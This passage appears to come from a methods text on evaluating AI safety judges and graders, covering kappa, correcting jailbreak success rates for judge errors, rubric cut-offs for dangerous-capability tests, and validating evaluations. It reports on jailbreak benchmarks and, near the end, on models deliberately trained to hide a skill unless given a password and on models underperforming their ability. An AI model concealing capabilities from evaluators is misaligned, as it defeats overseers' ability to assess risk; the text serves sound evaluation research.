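Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the classifier's labels and the true labels were each assigned at random, with their shares of positives unchanged. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier's labels match the true labels on 10 of the 12 exchanges, or 0.833. A third of the labels in each set are harmful, so chance agreement is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.556, and kappa is 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

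Kappa depends on the base rate. The table shows this for a judge with 90% recall and a 3% FPR on sets with different shares of positive replies.

| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 0.87 |
| 5% | 96.7% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 96.9% | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 0.05 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but agreement rises and kappa falls sharply. Neither figure is comparable across test sets with different class mixes, so a paper should also report recall and the FPR.

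Kappa is still useful for identifying some judges whose agreement rates make them look better than they are. In Mu's second collection, only 73 of the 330 replies were successful attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would agree with people 77.9% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with people on 85.5% of replies. Its published precision and F1 imply that it found 55 attacks, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms, which gives a kappa of 0.60.

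Kappa over several classes can hide a judge's failure on one of them. On a second set of 900 replies, one of Bin Safi's small judges agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.451, but never labelled a reply "compliance". If the labels were reduced to whether a reply complied, agreement would be 85.8% and kappa exactly zero. The reference judge itself probably undercounted compliance. Human annotators who labelled 99 replies from the first set found a compliance rate of 27.1% after weighting, while the reference judge's rate on the same replies was 16.5%.

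People also agree less about harm than about refusal. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 prompt–reply pairs, and report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harmful replies. Two annotators applied Röttger and colleagues' three classes to replies to 450 short prompts, with kappa values from 0.89 to 0.97.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

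*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts. Both judges missed 13.2% of the successful attacks, but the keyword judge had an FPR of 53.2% and the GPT-4 judge 4.8%. Together with the published agreement rates, these figures imply that about 38% of the attacks succeeded. The keyword judge would have classified 66% of the attacks as successful, and the GPT-4 judge 36%.

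If the judge's error rates are known, this distortion can be undone. Let θ be the true rate, and let specificity be 1 − FPR. The earlier formula for the flag rate then becomes

observed rate = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The correction requires recall to be higher than the false positive rate.

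If a judge has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 97%, an observed compliance rate of 5% implies a true rate of (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%, so more than half of the responses it labels as compliant are false positives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and miss rates, which for this judge is 0.03 / 0.13, or 23%.

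The same pattern appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where a judge with a recall of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% decided whether two reviews made the same criticism. That judge's false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is 19.9%, so correcting for them changed raw rates of about 20% by less than a percentage point. The same formula would lower a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

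If the first judge marks 2% of replies as compliant, the estimated compliance rate is −1.1%, which is impossible. With an FPR of 3%, the judge should mark about 30 of 1,000 replies even if the model never complies, but it marked 20. A count that low would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. More likely, the FPR is lower on these replies than on the human-labelled ones, perhaps because the labelled sample contained harder cases. Rounding the estimate up to zero would hide the evidence that the measured FPR may not apply to these replies.

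The correction also widens the interval. Suppose the judge marks 50 of 1,000 replies as compliant, and the evaluators measured its error rates on 200 compliant and 200 non-compliant replies. Without accounting for the judge's errors, the interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5% and excludes the corrected estimate of 2.3%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity, runs from 0% to 5.1%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the FPR, because nearly all the replies are non-compliant. Keeping the total at 400 labels but using 300 non-compliant replies and 100 compliant ones would reduce the margin from 3.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues propose choosing this split after a small pilot.

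No correction can recover the true rate from a judge that finds almost nothing. The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is zero for Bin Safi's judge that never answered "compliance". *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that monitor customer-service transactions, argues that a reported failure rate of 0% from a judge with low recall puts no limit on the true rate. That is right if nobody has measured the recall, but if recall is known to be 20%, zero flags in 1,000 cases still limits the true rate to about 1.5%.

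### When the judge errs differently on two models

When one judge is used to compare two models, its errors cancel only if it makes them equally often on both. Suppose the judge's recall for compliance is 90% on both models, but it mistakes more of model B's refusals for compliance because they are long and discuss the forbidden topic.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance rate | 10% | 8% |
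| Judge's FPR | 1% | 5% |
| Observed rate | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Corrected with the average FPR, 3% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Corrected with each model's own FPR | 10% | 8% |

The observed rates put the models in the wrong order, and correcting both with the same error rates makes the wrong gap slightly larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's right-or-wrong marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the result with error rates shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a recall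 + specificity − 1 of only 0.09. The correction divides by this number, which magnifies every error elevenfold.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++. It starts from the rate that human labellers found in a sample of the model's own replies, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all replies and its rate on that sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the gap, estimating it at about 15 points.

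Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it stays correct when the share of positives differs between the test replies and the labelled replies, provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's results show that recall and specificity can differ greatly between models. Comparing models' safety therefore seems to require human labels for some of each model's replies, if only to check that the judge's error rates are similar.

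*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checks its judge against human labels. A human annotator labelled 250 replies from four versions of an attack, with extra cases near the judge's cut-off, where errors matter most. Agreement was 80.0% and kappa was 0.594. Using the human labels instead of the judge's would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points, but not the main ordering of the versions.

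### Grading attempts at dangerous tasks

Tests for dangerous capability usually give a model many attempts at a task, such as breaking into a practice network or planning a laboratory procedure, and a grader marks each one. If a single success counts as evidence of the capability, even a grader with a low error rate can produce a false finding. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing at least one of 100 failed attempts.

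Requiring two passes reduces this to 26%, but it makes a rare real success easier to miss. Reading every pass is better, since the grader would produce only one false pass on average. These calculations assume independent errors. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and the grader keeps accepting it, false passes will cluster, and requiring two won't help much.

A program can grade some tasks, for example by checking whether the model retrieved a secret file. Written answers about weapons need a rubric, which lists the elements a useful answer would contain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests jailbreaks in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, explosives and radiological weapons. The grader passes a reply that scores at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the share of rubric elements it contains.

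This grader agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of 600 replies. Its FPR was 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. A low FPR suits a public ranking because few reported jailbreaks will be false, but the missed ones will tend to make the reported success rates too low.

### How the cut-off decides the verdict

A rubric verdict often depends on two cut-offs, one for each answer and one for the whole set. In the red-teaming described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers reached half of an unprotected model's rubric score on more than five of the eight questions. They also paid a bonus for each "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. A method whose eight answers earn 95%, 80%, 70%, 62%, 58%, 52%, 45% and 20% of the unprotected score would count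 as high-risk, because six of them exceed half.

| Cut-off for each answer | Answers that pass | High-risk vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7 | Yes |
| 50% | 6 | Yes |
| 55% | 5 | No |
| 75% | 2 | No |

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 55% reverses the verdict, and noise in the grading can reverse it too. If each score varied between gradings with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the method would count as a high-risk vulnerability in only about two thirds of gradings at the 50% cut-off. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the scores or giving the verdict at several cut-offs.

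Grader errors can also affect whether a jailbreak meets the second cut-off. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal in a field if it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 requests. If the grader missed 33% of real successes in biology on every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would score 67% on average and usually fail the test. But Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the grader must miss a smaller share of successes on the strongest attacks.

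How they chose the labelled replies may explain this. For the two models they could often jailbreak, they took equal numbers of replies that the grader had passed and failed. The published rates imply that about 4% of the passes and roughly 30% of the fails were wrong. If those shares held for every attack, the grader's recall would be 97% on an attack where it passed 90% of replies, but about 26% on one where it passed 10%. Recall measured on such a balanced sample therefore can't be applied to a particular attack.

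### The verdict that a model has a capability

People can label the same attempts that a grader labels, so recall, the FPR and calibration all apply to the grader. But the verdict that a model could give someone real help towards a weapon concerns a single model, and usually nobody knows whether it is correct. There is no set of models known to be dangerous or safe on which to count errors, so nobody can compute an ROC curve or a calibration error for the verdict, however well the grader performs.

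Even perfect grading would leave a gap between measuring refusal and measuring dangerous capability. Timm and colleagues' labellers were red-teamers, not weapons specialists, and they judged whether an answer was specific and usable enough for a specialist to assess. They did not check whether the answer was accurate or would help anyone succeed.

One real success in 100 attempts proves that a model can sometimes do a task, but 100 failures show only that its success rate is probably below 3% with those prompts, tools and time limits. Someone with better tools or more patience might get better results, and the model's training might make it perform below its ability.

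Evaluators can test their procedure on models they have trained so that they know which ones have a given skill. They might teach one model a skill it lacked and train another to conceal a skill unless the prompt contains a password. A separate team then runs the usual tests, without knowing which model is which, and judges whether each one has the skill. If the team detects the skill in eight of ten models that have it and wrongly reports it in one of ten that lack it, the procedure has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

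With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide: 49% to 94% for recall and 2% to 40% for the FPR. Training twenty models is expensive, though using small models and harmless stand-in skills would reduce the cost. A bigger problem is that a model trained to hide a skill may not resemble one that came to hide it in some other way. Further training might easily undo the first kind of concealment but not the second. Failure on these models therefore shows that a procedure is inadequate, but success is weaker evidence that it works.

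Controlled trials measure more directly how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Some participants attempt a safe version of the task with the model, others attempt it without, and the two groups' success rates are compared. These trials are slow, and their results may not apply to real attackers, who may be more skilled or more determined than the participants.

Evaluators can also state their verdicts as probabilities of events whose outcomes will later be known, such as a 20% chance that an outside team will get the model to complete a named task within six months. With forecasts for many models and tasks, they could compute Brier scores and reliability diagrams as they would for any other classifier. These metrics would measure how well evaluators predict what testers find, which is not the same as what an attacker could achieve.
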